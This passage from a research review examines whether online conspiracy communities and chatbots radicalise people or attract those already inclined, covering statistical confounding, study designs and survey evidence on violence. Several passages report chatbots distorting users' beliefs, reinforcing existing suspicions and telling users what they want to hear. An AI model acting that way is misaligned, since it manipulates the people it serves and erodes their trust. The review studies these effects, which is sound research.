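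Second, words expressing anger and anxiety became less common in all four groups. The researchers use a model of radicalisation in which emotional vulnerability comes first and social bonds come later, so they read this decline as compatible with people moving through the model's stages. Habib and colleagues, by contrast, treat rising anger as a warning sign. The two communities may really differ, but if both a rise and a fall in anger can count as radicalisation, anger alone is a poor indicator of whether someone is radicalising.

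### Born, made or never engaged

Samory and Mitra (2018), in *Conspiracies Online*, found that people follow different paths depending on how they arrive. They studied people who discussed one of four events in r/conspiracy within a month of its happening: the shootings at Sandy Hook and in Aurora, the Boston Marathon bombing and the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. They compared three groups with each other:

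- **Veterans** had posted in r/conspiracy before the event.
- **Converts** already used Reddit but first posted in r/conspiracy after it.
- **Joiners** were new to Reddit altogether.

Veterans started with fairly low engagement in r/conspiracy and became much more engaged over time. Joiners were highly engaged from the beginning, while converts became somewhat more engaged, but never highly engaged. The researchers suggest that joiners may have been predisposed to conspiracy theories and that repeated exposure may have drawn veterans further in. If so, both selection and socialisation occur, but in different people.

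The evidence that joiners are "born" is weaker than it looks. To measure engagement, Samory and Mitra ranked the forums each person used by how much the person posted in them, then divided the rank of r/conspiracy by the number of forums. Someone who posts only in r/conspiracy automatically gets the maximum score of 1, and someone who uses two forums can't score below 0.5. A person who uses 50 forums can score as low as 0.02. Joiners used the fewest forums, so their scores would tend to be high even if they had no special enthusiasm. They also spent the largest share of their other activity in related conspiracy forums, a measure without this flaw, so the result is probably not just an artefact. (Some joiners may also have been old users with new accounts.)

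The pattern among veterans has a different problem because it includes only people who stayed. Some of them probably became more engaged because of what they read and whom they met, but they may also have been the people most likely to do so when they joined.

### How people describe their own conversion

Members of far-right and manosphere communities often say that they were "redpilled", after a scene in the film *The Matrix* in which a red pill reveals the truth about the world. Bellingcat's *From Memes to Infowars* (Evans, 2018) collected such accounts from the leaked chats of 75 fascist activists and found that 39 credited the internet with redpilling them. *Conspiracy, misinformation, radicalisation*, which draws on three waves of research with current and former members of fringe communities, describes a long process in which people become more invested over several stages.

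These accounts include things missing from Reddit data, such as years of reading without commenting or a video that a friend sent. They are also the nearest thing to direct evidence about beliefs. But people tend to remember their past selves in ways that fit their current story. A current member may want to believe they were an ordinary person convinced by the evidence, and a former member may find it easier to blame an algorithm than their own earlier resentments. The accounts also come only from people who were convinced, so they leave out anyone who watched the same videos and found them ridiculous.

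Relatives can correct some of this, because they knew the person beforehand. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) used posts from r/QAnonCasualties, a forum for people whose relatives or friends have adopted QAnon, the theory that Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers. It identified six typical patterns, or "personas", in these accounts and linked them to the emotional harm the writers described.

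Relatives' accounts of a loving parent becoming a stranger are good evidence that some people change a great deal. But people are unlikely to write to a forum about a relative who lost interest after a month, so these accounts can't show how common such changes are. Relatives may also have overlooked the person's earlier suspicions, which seem important only in hindsight.

### Bans and departures

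If a community keeps its members extreme, removing it should make them less so. Bans are a rough test of this, and their effects on activity are mixed. Reviewing earlier research, Russo and colleagues report that people whose communities were banned became less active on mainstream platforms, but some moved to fringe platforms and may have brought antisocial behaviour back with them. Attanasio and colleagues describe research in which QAnon supporters rebuilt their networks elsewhere after Reddit banned them. They also cite a study of r/The_Donald, where activity and toxicity fell briefly, then rebounded, after Reddit "quarantined" the forum, which made it less visible without closing it.

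*Identifying and Characterizing Behavioral Classes of Radicalization* (Wang, Luceri and colleagues, 2023) found that moderation on Twitter substantially reduced the endorsement that hyperactive QAnon accounts received, but did not deter the accounts that spread QAnon content to others.

Bans can reduce how much people post and how many others they reach, at least on the platform that imposes them. But we can't tell much from bans about whether beliefs are reversible, because someone who goes quiet after one may have begun to doubt their beliefs, found another forum or just become more careful. The people who follow a community to a new platform are probably its most committed members, so they may seem more extreme there even if the move didn't radicalise them.

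People also leave voluntarily. In *Pathways through Conspiracy*, people whose involvement was falling had never picked up as much insider language as the more committed groups. They talked with a wider range of people and increasingly kept to specialised topics. Phadke and colleagues see this as a possible route to recovery, citing earlier research in which encouragement from trusted friends and evidence-based counterarguments helped people give up conspiracy beliefs. But a person who stops discussing conspiracy theories may still believe them. Since these people differed from committed members early on, their departure may also reflect selection in who stays.

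People do seem to stay longer in conspiracy communities than in other forums. *Why Conspiracy Theory Communities Endure* (Batzdorfer, Samory and Banisch, 2026) studied 2,711 users of Voat, a lightly moderated alternative to Reddit that closed in 2020. After accounting for posting habits and votes, people dropped out of other forums at 1.8 times the rate they dropped out of conspiracy forums at any given time. This could be because conspiracy communities make people more likely to stay, or because they attract people whose interests last unusually long.

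### Which outcomes change?

The clearest change is in how active people are. Unsolicited contact appears to make people more likely to post in an extreme community, and some members then become much more involved. Members' vocabulary also changes, as it does among beer reviewers. Anger and toxicity vary with the community and the occasion, and some of the apparent change probably comes from people posting in angrier places.

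The way people write elsewhere is more stable. Corso and colleagues' network could not distinguish people's comments in mainstream forums before and after they joined r/conspiracy, though it might have missed a small change. The scores that Lahnala and colleagues measured roughly levelled off after people joined incel forums.

The Voat data contain another hint of stability. Batzdorfer and colleagues recorded an "upshift" whenever the forums a person used were more conspiratorial on average than in the previous week. After one upshift, the odds of another the following week were about 70% lower. We would expect this if most people fluctuate around a fairly constant level, but not if they steadily move deeper into conspiracy communities.

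Beliefs are the most important outcome for radicalisation, but they have the least evidence. The monthly surveys of conspiracy beliefs probably included few people who join such communities, and the accounts of dramatic conversions come from people chosen because they converted. Enhancement is the most plausible model overall, though the size of the change after joining is uncertain and probably varies a lot between people and communities. The 2025 claim that people do not radicalise through the community may be true of most people who comment in r/conspiracy once or twice, but there is enough evidence of influence to reject it as a general rule.

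## Can posts or chat logs separate selection from influence?

Posts and chat logs usually can't separate selection from influence on their own. They record what people wrote and when, but not everything that led them to write it, join a forum or open a chatbot. To separate the two, researchers need either an assumption about those unseen causes or an experiment. Chatbot companies are much better placed to run such an experiment than anyone studying Reddit from outside.

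### Why an unseen trait gets in the way

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends, Joey and Ian. Joey jumps off a bridge, and Ian follows. Joey may have inspired Ian. Or they may have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and both jumped out of the same taste for thrills. Or the bridge may be collapsing, and jumping is safer than staying. Restraining Joey would help to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him.

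The two statisticians draw the problem as a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. Ian and Joey each have a trait that researchers can't see. Each trait affects that person's behaviour, and both traits affect whether the two become friends, because similar people tend to become friends. Ian's earlier behaviour also affects his later behaviour. Researchers want to measure the arrow from Joey's earlier behaviour to Ian's later behaviour.

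Unfortunately, Joey's past behaviour will predict Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. Joey's behaviour is a clue to Joey's trait. Since they are friends, Joey's trait is a clue to Ian's, which affects what Ian does next.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose half of all people are suspicious and post about secret plots in 60% of weeks, while the other half do so in 10% of weeks. People befriend only others in their own half, and nobody influences anybody. The chance that Ian posts about a plot this week is then 53% if his friend Joey posted about one last week, and 25% if Joey didn't.

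An obvious remedy is to take account of what Ian was already doing, but this only partly works. If Ian did not post about a plot last week, his chance of doing so this week is still 46% if Joey did and 18% if Joey didn't, because one quiet week is weak evidence of what kind of person Ian is. (A long history would help more in this example, where the trait never changes and affects every week's posts in the same way. Real people are less consistent.)

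Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unseen trait affects both who associates with whom and what they do, observational data cannot separate selection from influence without further assumptions. Researchers can address this by measuring either everything about the trait that affects behaviour or everything about it that affects who associates with whom. Either is enough to account for the link the trait creates between people's associations and their behaviour.

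Matching people on recorded characteristics relies on the same assumption. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among friends that matched people on 46 characteristics. That is far more than any of the Reddit studies used, but matching still can't remove selection on anything those characteristics failed to capture. Um (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence*, found that ignoring hidden similarity between friends can make estimates of influence too low as well as too high.

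Influence can also look like the effect of a stable trait, which is a problem for the claim about r/conspiracy. In one of Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, people had one of two fixed traits and mostly befriended others with the same trait. Everyone started with one of two options, chosen at random, and occasionally someone copied a friend's choice. The trait had no effect on these choices but soon predicted them, and which option each trait predicted switched during a single run. Conspiracy theories could spread this way among, say, young men who mostly talk to each other. Writing like a young man would then predict joining r/conspiracy, even if being young and male doesn't make anyone more suspicious.

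Corso, Russo and colleagues (2025) drew their own causal graph in *Early linguistic fingerprints of online users who engage with conspiracy communities*, an earlier version of their Reddit paper. In the graph, an unseen mindset affects both whether people join r/conspiracy and how they write elsewhere, and joining may also affect how they write. They had no separate measure of the mindset, so they assumed that commenting in r/conspiracy was evidence of it. Because of that assumption, they couldn't use the commenters' distinctive language to show that the mindset exists.

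With chatbots, one part of the problem disappears because a chatbot doesn't seek out the user as a friend might. But an unseen trait can still affect both how someone uses a chatbot and what they believe, and the chatbot's answers depend on what the user types. If people who receive many agreeable answers about secret plots later hold more extreme views, the answers may have persuaded them, or they may have received those answers because they kept asking about plots.

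### How extremism can seem to rise when nobody changes

Who stays and who leaves can create an apparent trend. Suppose 1,000 people have just started using a chatbot. Of these, 100 are inclined to extremist topics and raise them in 30% of weeks, while the other 900 do so in 1% of weeks. In an average week at the start, 30 people from the first group and 9 from the second raise such a topic, or 3.9% of all users.

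Now suppose that nobody's habits change, but 90% of the inclined users stay each month, compared with 70% of the others. After six months, about 53 inclined users (100 × 0.9⁶) and 106 others (900 × 0.7⁶) remain.

| Months | Inclined users | Other users | People raising extremist topics in a week | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 39 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 441 | 29 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 66 | 216 | 22 | 7.8% |
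| 6 | 53 | 106 | 17 | 10.7% |

The number of people who raise extremist topics has fallen by more than half. The rate has nearly tripled, but only because inclined users went from a tenth of all users to a third. A graph of the rate would make it look as if the chatbot were radicalising people.

Following each person separately removes this error. The 53 inclined users still raise extremist topics in 30% of weeks and the other 106 still do so in 1%, so the average change per person is zero.

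Real data can mislead in the same way. Barbosa and colleagues found that the average Reddit comment became shorter over the years, although each year's group of newcomers wrote longer comments as time passed. In Anthropic (2026), a report on how people use the company's chatbot Claude, conversations were about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users, after controlling for things like task, model and country. The earlier users may have learned from experience. But as the report acknowledges, they may have been different from the start, and the data leave out people who signed up early and then stopped using Claude.

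In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) checked this kind of explanation by following about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. As a group, Copilot users came to write more complex messages and attempt more demanding tasks, but individuals barely changed. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, while the change in the whole population was about three times as large, mostly because new users had different habits from earlier ones. People who went on to use Copilot heavily also differed from other users from the beginning.

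This suggests that selection explains much of the apparent change in chatbot logs. But Hicke and Tomlinson measured habits such as message length and type of task, which may be more stable than beliefs. They also looked for changes that users had in common, so some users could have changed a lot in opposite directions without affecting the average.

Following individuals also doesn't rule out a life event that changes both chatbot use and belief. Suppose that 10 of the 106 other users lose their jobs. They have more time and more worries, so they start using the chatbot every evening. They also begin to listen to a friend who blames a hidden elite, and they raise extremist topics in 20% of weeks instead of 1%. Each user's rate rises twentyfold as their use increases, but the chatbot caused none of the rise. The job loss and the friend may not appear in the logs.

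(Heavier use also raises a weekly rate automatically. If 1 in 100 of a person's conversations touches on an extremist topic, it will come up in about 5% of weeks at 5 conversations a week and about 40% of weeks at 50. Counting per conversation avoids this.)

### Who gets into the data, and when

Many studies of radicalisation begin with people who radicalised and look backwards. A researcher who reads the old chats of violent extremists will probably find warning signs, but cannot tell whether those signs predict violence without also reading the chats of similar people who never became violent. Choosing forums by outcome can also distort results. Corso and colleagues considered studying the forums where r/conspiracy users were most active, but found that this produced an anomalous pattern of activity, so they chose forums by number of subscribers instead.

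Researchers outside the companies often depend on people who agree to share their chats, and these people are not typical either. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, donated their chat histories. People who had used the service for longer were more likely to donate. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to correct the results, but a poor estimate would make the correction unreliable. Hicke and Tomlinson found that users in WildChat, a large public collection of chats from people who received free access in return for sharing them, resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its typical ones.

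Influence can look like selection when exposure happens before the data begin, as when people read r/conspiracy for months before their first comment. A chatbot company has a record of every answer it gave, but a user's first conversation may still come after months of watching videos or talking to a competitor's chatbot. The first conversation can also be hard to identify. Hicke and Tomlinson had to treat people as new if they had not used Copilot in the first three months of the data.

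People may also start using a chatbot at an unusually bad time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 and describes people turning to the chatbot in a crisis. Suppose someone's distress usually varies around 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and they sign up when it reaches 8. A month later it will probably be closer to 4 even if the chatbot has no effect, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the chatbot adds 1 point to their distress, they might end up at 5, and a before-and-after comparison would still show an improvement of 3 points. Similarly, a chatbot could seem to calm people who arrive furious after a break-up, even while it slightly prolongs their anger.

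### Research designs that help

Chat logs cover a wide range of people and topics in ordinary life, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that they were not designed to show whether a model's answers change its users. How much researchers can learn from the logs depends on which comparisons they make.

| Design | What it could identify in chatbot data | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
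| Comparing people with their own past | Whether individuals raise extremist topics more often than they used to | Life events, news, greater willingness to confide |
| Matched controls over the same dates | Whether heavy users change more than similar light users | Differences that nobody recorded |
| Modelling use and language together | Whether heavier use tends to come before more extreme language or after it | Anything unseen that drives both |
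| A sudden outside change | Whether an update or an outage changed what existing users write | Other events at the same time, changes in who uses the chatbot |
| Random assignment | Whether one version of a chatbot changes people more than another | Dropping out, short follow-up, rare outcomes |

Matched controls are most useful when researchers follow both people in a pair over the same weeks, so that any news story or chatbot update reaches both. For example, two people could sign up in the same week and have similar first conversations before one becomes a heavy user. But whatever made that person use the chatbot more may also have changed their beliefs.

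A placebo test can reveal some of these hidden differences. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) describes an earlier study that applied popular methods for measuring influence between friends to teenagers' acne, height and headaches. The methods found apparent effects on all three, even though having a tall friend doesn't make a teenager taller. This was probably because friends already resembled each other or shared the same surroundings.

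Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that a suitable pair of placebo variables can correct such errors as well as detect them. The pair must consist of an outcome that the supposed influence can't affect and an exposure that can't affect the real outcome, and both must be related to the unseen trait. For chatbots, the placebo outcome could be people's social media posts from before they first used one. If a method finds that heavy chatbot use this year "affects" posts from two years ago, the apparent effect is selection.

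Models that track both people's networks and their behaviour try to estimate selection and influence together. *Why echo chambers form and network interventions fail* (2018) describes the most popular kind, which has four parts: how often people get a chance to change their contacts, which contacts they then choose, how often they get a chance to change their behaviour, and what they change it to. To study a chatbot, researchers could replace contacts with how much each person uses it and in what way.

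Estimates of influence can change considerably when a model also includes selection. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) reviews a study of 125 pupils in five new school classes that tested whether classmates who talked to each other influenced each other's taste in television. In a model with influence alone, four of the five estimates of influence were statistically significant at the 5% level. None were significant after the researcher added selection and whether pupils named the same programmes, but because the two were added together, selection may not account for the whole change. According to the review, selection in established groups may also be over before a study begins. Shalizi and Thomas note that these models still rely on the assumption that the recorded characteristics capture everything that affects both contacts and behaviour.

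It is sometimes possible to infer the missing trait from the network itself. If similar people cluster together, a person's position among the clusters is a clue to what they are like. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, use a model of roughly this form:

behaviour next week = a + b × own behaviour this week + c × friends' behaviour this week + d × position in the network + noise

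Here, c is the influence of friends. For certain kinds of network, the estimate of c provably approaches the true value as the network grows. This requires that a person's position captures every trait that affects who is friends with whom, that other unseen traits are unrelated to position, and that friendships stay the same during the study. The method might be worth trying on Reddit, where people reply to each other and share forums. Chatbot users mostly talk to the chatbot alone, so there is usually no network to analyze.

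A sudden outside change helps separate selection from influence if it affects people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. The publicity around Epstein's death also changed who came to r/conspiracy and what there was to discuss, which makes it a less than ideal test. YouTube's 2019 change to its recommendations raises similar problems. Chatbot updates may seem to have fewer of these problems because the company chooses the date. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions became more common, especially from around June 2025, at about the time Anthropic released new models.

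The researchers could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more willing to confide in Claude, or whether different people were now rating conversations. They also note that the increase built up over several months rather than jumping when the models came out, so the release can't fully explain it. But a new model that slowly changed its users would also produce a gradual increase. A better test would follow existing users and give each of them the new model at a randomly chosen time.

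Random assignment solves the problem of unseen traits because chance, rather than personality, decides which treatment each person gets. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

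Even a randomised trial can give a misleading result if researchers count only the users who stay. Suppose a company randomly assigns some users a version of its chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, and this annoys the inclined users in the earlier example until only 70% of them stay each month, the same as everyone else. After six months, the rate of extremist topics among the remaining users would still be 3.9%, compared with 10.7% for the ordinary version. The new version would seem to have prevented radicalisation, when it had only driven more of the inclined users away. To avoid this error, the company would have to survey everyone it assigned to either version, including those who left.

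The trial would also have to be large, because few people radicalise. If 1 user in 1,000 normally moved towards extremism within a year and one version of a chatbot doubled that rate, the trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most university laboratories could not run a trial that size, but a company with millions of users easily could.

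## Does a conspiratorial mindset predict extremism and violence?

People with a stronger conspiratorial mindset are more likely to approve of political violence and to say they might take part in it. It is less certain that they are more likely to commit violence, and the great majority never do. The Reddit studies mostly predict whether someone will post in a forum, so attitudes to violence, intentions to take part and violent acts each need separate evidence.

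### Support for violence

*The relationship between conspiracy theory beliefs and political violence* (Enders, Klofstad and Uscinski, 2024) uses four American surveys from 2020 to 2022 to compare belief in 44 conspiracy theories with support for political violence. Belief in 42 of the theories correlated with greater support for violence. The average correlation was 0.30, and the highest was 0.51, for the theory that people have deliberately exaggerated the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. Popular theories tended to have weaker correlations than fringe ones.

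The researchers also measured the mindset itself, using statements such as "Much of our lives are being controlled by plots hatched in secret places". Its correlation with support for violence rose from 0.14 in 2012 to 0.43 in 2022, so the share of variation in support that it accounted for rose from about 2% to about 18%. They suggest that growing polarisation or Donald Trump's rhetoric might explain the rise. But the surveys up to 2018 were part of a large academic election study, while the later ones used samples from the company Qualtrics, so some of the rise may be due to a change in who answered.

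Also, "support" here only means agreeing that Americans may sometimes use violence to show that they disagree with the government. Someone thinking of the American Revolution could agree with that.

den Elzen, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Violent Radicalization and Conspiracy Belief in Dutch Youth Aged 16–25*, asked more specific questions, such as how far people approved of violence to fight police injustice. Among their 2,297 participants, approval correlated with general conspiracy belief at 0.55. This is high partly because they used a statistical model to filter out measurement error, which tends to raise correlations. By contrast, Belton, Mulholland and Murphy (2025), in *Linking Conspiracy Beliefs with Violence*, reviewed 25 publications from 2000 to 2023 and found only a weak association with violent attitudes. The mindset does seem to go with approval of violence,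 but how closely depends on the questions, the people and probably the decade.

### Violent intentions

In the Dutch survey, the correlation between conspiracy belief and violent intentions was 0.48. The survey measured these intentions with questions such as how likely participants were to attack police officers they saw beating members of their group. About 7.5% of participants scored above the level that the questionnaire's developers treat as a sign of violent intentions.

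The link between a conspiratorial mindset and violence also depends on a person's other traits and beliefs. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Violent Extremist Intentions* (Rottweiler and Gill, 2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,502 Germans. People with a stronger conspiratorial mindset reported stronger violent intentions, but the relationship was much stronger among those who had little self-control, felt little moral obligation to obey the law, or were confident in their ability to get things done. A detector that measured only the mindset would therefore give the same score to people who can present very different risks.

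Surveys like these can't show whether the mindset causes violent intentions. Imhoff, Dieterle and Lamberty (2021) tested this in *Resolving the Puzzle of Conspiracy Worldview and Political Activism* with two experiments, on 194 and 402 people. They asked some participants to imagine living in a society full of secret plots and others to imagine one with few. Those who imagined the conspiratorial society were less willing to take part in ordinary politics and more willing to use illegal or violent means.

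Because the researchers assigned the scenarios, existing differences between people can't easily explain the result. But the result mainly shows that violence seems more reasonable if one accepts the premise that secret plotters run everything. Many people who suspect no such plot would agree that voting is pointless in a country where plotters decide who wins. The experiments don't measure how often people who actually hold this belief act on it.

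The conspiratorial mindset and violent intentions could also have a common cause. In *Conspiracy Theories and Extremism*, a guide for the British security research centre CREST, Rottweiler and Gill pooled studies of factors correlated with conspiracy belief. The strongest correlation, at 0.54, was with feeling discriminated against. Someone who feels mistreated by the authorities may come to suspect plots and to think violence is justified, without either belief causing the other.

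A panel study could help by measuring the mindset first and extremism later in the same people, but there is very little evidence of this kind, as Enders and colleagues note. As of September 2026, van der Velden, van Dam and colleagues (*Physically aggressive conspiracy believers often faced various psycho-social problems*) knew of no study that had repeatedly measured both conspiracy belief and physical aggression in the general population.

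### Violent acts

Most of the evidence on acts comes from asking people what they have done. Enders and colleagues asked about 2,000 Americans whether they had ever "committed violence for a political cause". The answers correlated with belief in each of 16 conspiracy theories, at 0.30 on average. In the Dutch survey, conspiracy belief correlated at only 0.20 with having damaged property for political or religious reasons, and at 0.20 with having threatened or attacked people for such reasons. (Den Elzen and colleagues say that about 7% of participants reported each kind of violence, but the numbers of people they give would be over 9%.)

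The American figure may be too high because a few careless or joking respondents can have a large effect on results about rare behaviour. Suppose 2% of people answer "yes" to every question, and 1% of the rest report political violence regardless of their beliefs. Belief in a theory that 5% of the rest accept would still correlate with reported violence at 0.43. The correlation would be only 0.11 if half of them accepted the theory.

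Enders and colleagues found much the same pattern, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.44. The less popular a theory was, the more strongly belief in it correlated with violence. They suggest that fringe theories attract people with antisocial personalities, which may well be true. They removed people who failed attention checks, but such checks don't catch everyone who answers insincerely.

Van der Velden and colleagues asked which conspiracy believers are aggressive. In spring 2023, they asked members of a Dutch panel about six kinds of problem, including anxiety and depression, money trouble and a lack of emotional support. Five to seven months later, they measured conspiracy belief and physical aggression, then compared people with high scores to people who scored zero. By their figures, 48% of believers were aggressive, compared with 18% of non-believers. But 74% of people who had had four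 or more problems were aggressive, compared with 10% of those who had had none. (These are not shares of the population, because the researchers left out everyone with middling scores.)

A person's earlier problems therefore seem to predict aggression better than conspiracy belief does. This may not hold for political violence, since the questionnaire covered behavior such as getting into fights. *Life events and change in support for political violence* found that, in the United States, stressful and other life events were rarely associated with a change in people's support for political violence.

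Evidence about people who have carried out serious attacks is scarcer still. Belton and colleagues found that research on actual violent behaviour covered only extremist offenders. Conspiracy theories are common in the propaganda of violent groups. *The truth is out there* compared texts from two violent extremist groups, two non-violent extremist groups and two moderate ones, and found that the violent groups used conspiracy theories most. But propagandists write to recruit people and justify attacks, so their texts are little help in predicting which readers will become violent.

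### Why attitudes and acts have different risk factors

*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combined 127 studies to compare risk factors for radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Age, education and other background characteristics generally had the weakest relationships with all three, while psychological factors and factors that also predict ordinary crime had the strongest.

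Most of the factors had correlations below 0.30. Measured against them, the mindset looks like a fairly strong correlate of radical attitudes, but an unremarkable one of violent acts if the Dutch figure of 0.20 is about right. (The comparison is rough, because single surveys often produce higher correlations than a pooled analysis.)

The same factor can matter more for one outcome than another. According to den Elzen and colleagues' summary of the review, being male and being unemployed predicted radical behaviour better than they predicted attitudes or intentions. Anger and a sense of injustice predicted intentions better than attitudes. There are several likely reasons for such differences:

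- **Acting takes more than a motive.** A person also needs an opportunity, some practical ability and a willingness to break the law. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite research in which low self-control, thrill-seeking, delinquent friends and a criminal record affected whether people with criminal attitudes went on to commit crimes.
- **Studies of acts often use a different comparison group.** Seven of the 12 studies of radical behaviour that the review describes compared terrorists with non-violent radicals. If both groups believe in secret plots, that belief can't distinguish them, even if it helped to radicalise them all.
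- **Attitudes and beliefs overlap.** Someone who says that the government secretly harms its citizens has already given a reason for approving of violence against it.
- **Rare outcomes have low correlations.** Suppose 1 person in 10,000 commits an attack, and a questionnaire is so good that the attackers are exactly the people with the highest scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation would still be only about 0.04.

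So a low correlation doesn't by itself make a risk factor useless. Knowing how many people with the mindset become extremists or commit violence is more informative than the correlation.

### How many never come near extremism?

Den Elzen and colleagues sorted their participants into six types. By their figures, 816 people belonged to the three types with high conspiracy belief:

| Radicalisation | High conspiracy belief (816 people) | Low conspiracy belief (1,481 people) |
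|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 42% | 51% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 38% |
| Heightened | 10% | 10% |

About 90% of the strong believers did not show heightened radicalisation, and strong believers were no more likely to show it than everyone else. This is surprising because conspiracy belief and approval of violence had a correlation of 0.55, so sorting people into a few types probably hid part of the relationship. For example, the people with heightened radicalisation and "low" conspiracy belief were only slightly below average in conspiracy belief.

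Even "heightened" radicalisation only means above average for this sample, and few of these people are likely to be extremists. They differed from other strong believers mostly in sex and politics. Among strong believers with heightened radicalisation, 70% were men and 48% placed themselves near either end of the political spectrum, compared with 23% and 17% of those with minimal radicalisation.

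Wolfowicz and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever engage in radical violence. If that rate applied to the 10% of strong believers with heightened radicalisation, fewer than 1 in 1,000 strong believers would engage in such violence. This estimate is rough because it combines different definitions and leaves out milder acts such as damaging property, but the true figure would have to be many times higher for the mindset alone to identify likely attackers.

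### From extremist beliefs to action

If most extremists never act, it is more useful to compare those who do with those who don't. *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* (Brown, Smith and colleagues, 2024) does this using posts from before people acted. It uses "radicalisation" to mean developing extremist beliefs and "mobilisation" to mean taking action.

The study included 26 people convicted of offences motivated by right-wing extremism and 48 right-wing extremists with no such conviction. All had used Iron March (a neo-Nazi message board), Gab (a social network) or Discord (a chat service). Of those convicted, three had committed offences that involved murder and seven had committed violent assault. Others had possessed banned material, made threats or distributed harmful content.

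The researchers first read about 33,000 posts by ten people from each group, without knowing who had been convicted:

| What the post contained | Later convicted | Not convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.77% | 0.06% |
| Action offline, such as putting up posters | 0.81% | 0.28% |
| Threats of violence | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| Advice on operating safely and effectively | 1.56% | 1.10% |
| Hateful content | 3.71% | 2.38% |
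| Debate within the group, including about ideology | 7.13% | 7.12% |
| Encouraging others to commit violence | 0.28% | 0.32% |

Posts about weapons were about 13 times as common among people later convicted as in the comparison group, while debate was equally common in both. But the weapons figures come from only about 95 posts in one group and 12 in the other, so one or two people who often posted about weapons could account for most of the difference. The statistical tests don't allow for this, because they treat every post as if a different person had written it.

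Brown and colleagues then trained classifiers on all 119,473 usable posts and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.71. It classified 77% of ten-post sets correctly, but always answering "not convicted" would have been right 73% of the time.

Talk of violent action was the most useful content for the classifiers, while hate speech and ideology lowered the predicted likelihood that the writer later acted. The researchers conclude that hateful content is not a sign of mobilisation. However, their own reading of the posts found that people who were later convicted posted more hateful content, which complicates that conclusion.

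The subject of the posts was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61 when used alone. Most of the improvement came from adding features such as punctuation and post length. People who later acted used more punctuation and wrote longer posts. Brown and colleagues suggest that this reflects emotional intensity, but it could also reflect where people were writing. Convicted people wrote 91% of the posts from Iron March and only 10% of those from Discord, and people tend to write longer posts on a message board than in a chat. A classifier could therefore do better than chance partly by distinguishing between the platforms.

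The "violent action" topic has a similar problem. Its typical words include "Charlottesville", "rally", "torch" and "shirt", so it partly captures talk about the 2017 far-right rally there. The topic might work less well for someone planning an attack alone.

This study did not measure the conspiratorial mindset, so it can't directly compare planning with style of thought. But signs of planning probably predict who will act better than a conspiratorial outlook does, because obtaining weapons or scouting a location is part of preparing an attack, while many people with a conspiratorial outlook will never attack anyone. However, such signs are rare even in the posts of people who go on to act. More than 99% of posts by people later convicted did not mention weapons, so someone who read only a few would probably have seen no warning.

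## Do chatbots change extreme beliefs, or attract people who already hold them?

Chatbots probably do both. In randomised experiments, one conversation with a chatbot changed how strongly people believed a conspiracy theory, and it could raise belief about as easily as lower it. In everyday use, chatbots seem to strengthen existing suspicions more often than they introduce new ones, and people tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them. Whether any of this leads to extremism is much less certain, because the experiments are short and studies of real conversations can rarely show what people believed beforehand.

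### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiment is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory or, for a randomly chosen comparison group, discussed something unrelated. Among people who received the counterarguments, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

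Later experiments suggest that the chatbot persuades people mainly through the facts it presents, and that its arguments also succeed when people think they are talking to a human expert. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when there are few facts to cite. Its experiments took place within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). All the participants already suspected a conspiracy.

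Belief in the theory a person had described, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, fell 7.0 points more after the Trump conversations and 7.5 points more after the Kirk conversations than it did among people who chatted about something else. It also fell about 6 points more than it did among people who just read a list of known facts. Because so little was known about Trump's attacker, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on open questions and reminders that it was too early to be sure.

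The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was caught hiding on Trump's property. People who had earlier argued with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. But in a follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to whether the 872 participants suspected a conspiracy behind a mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

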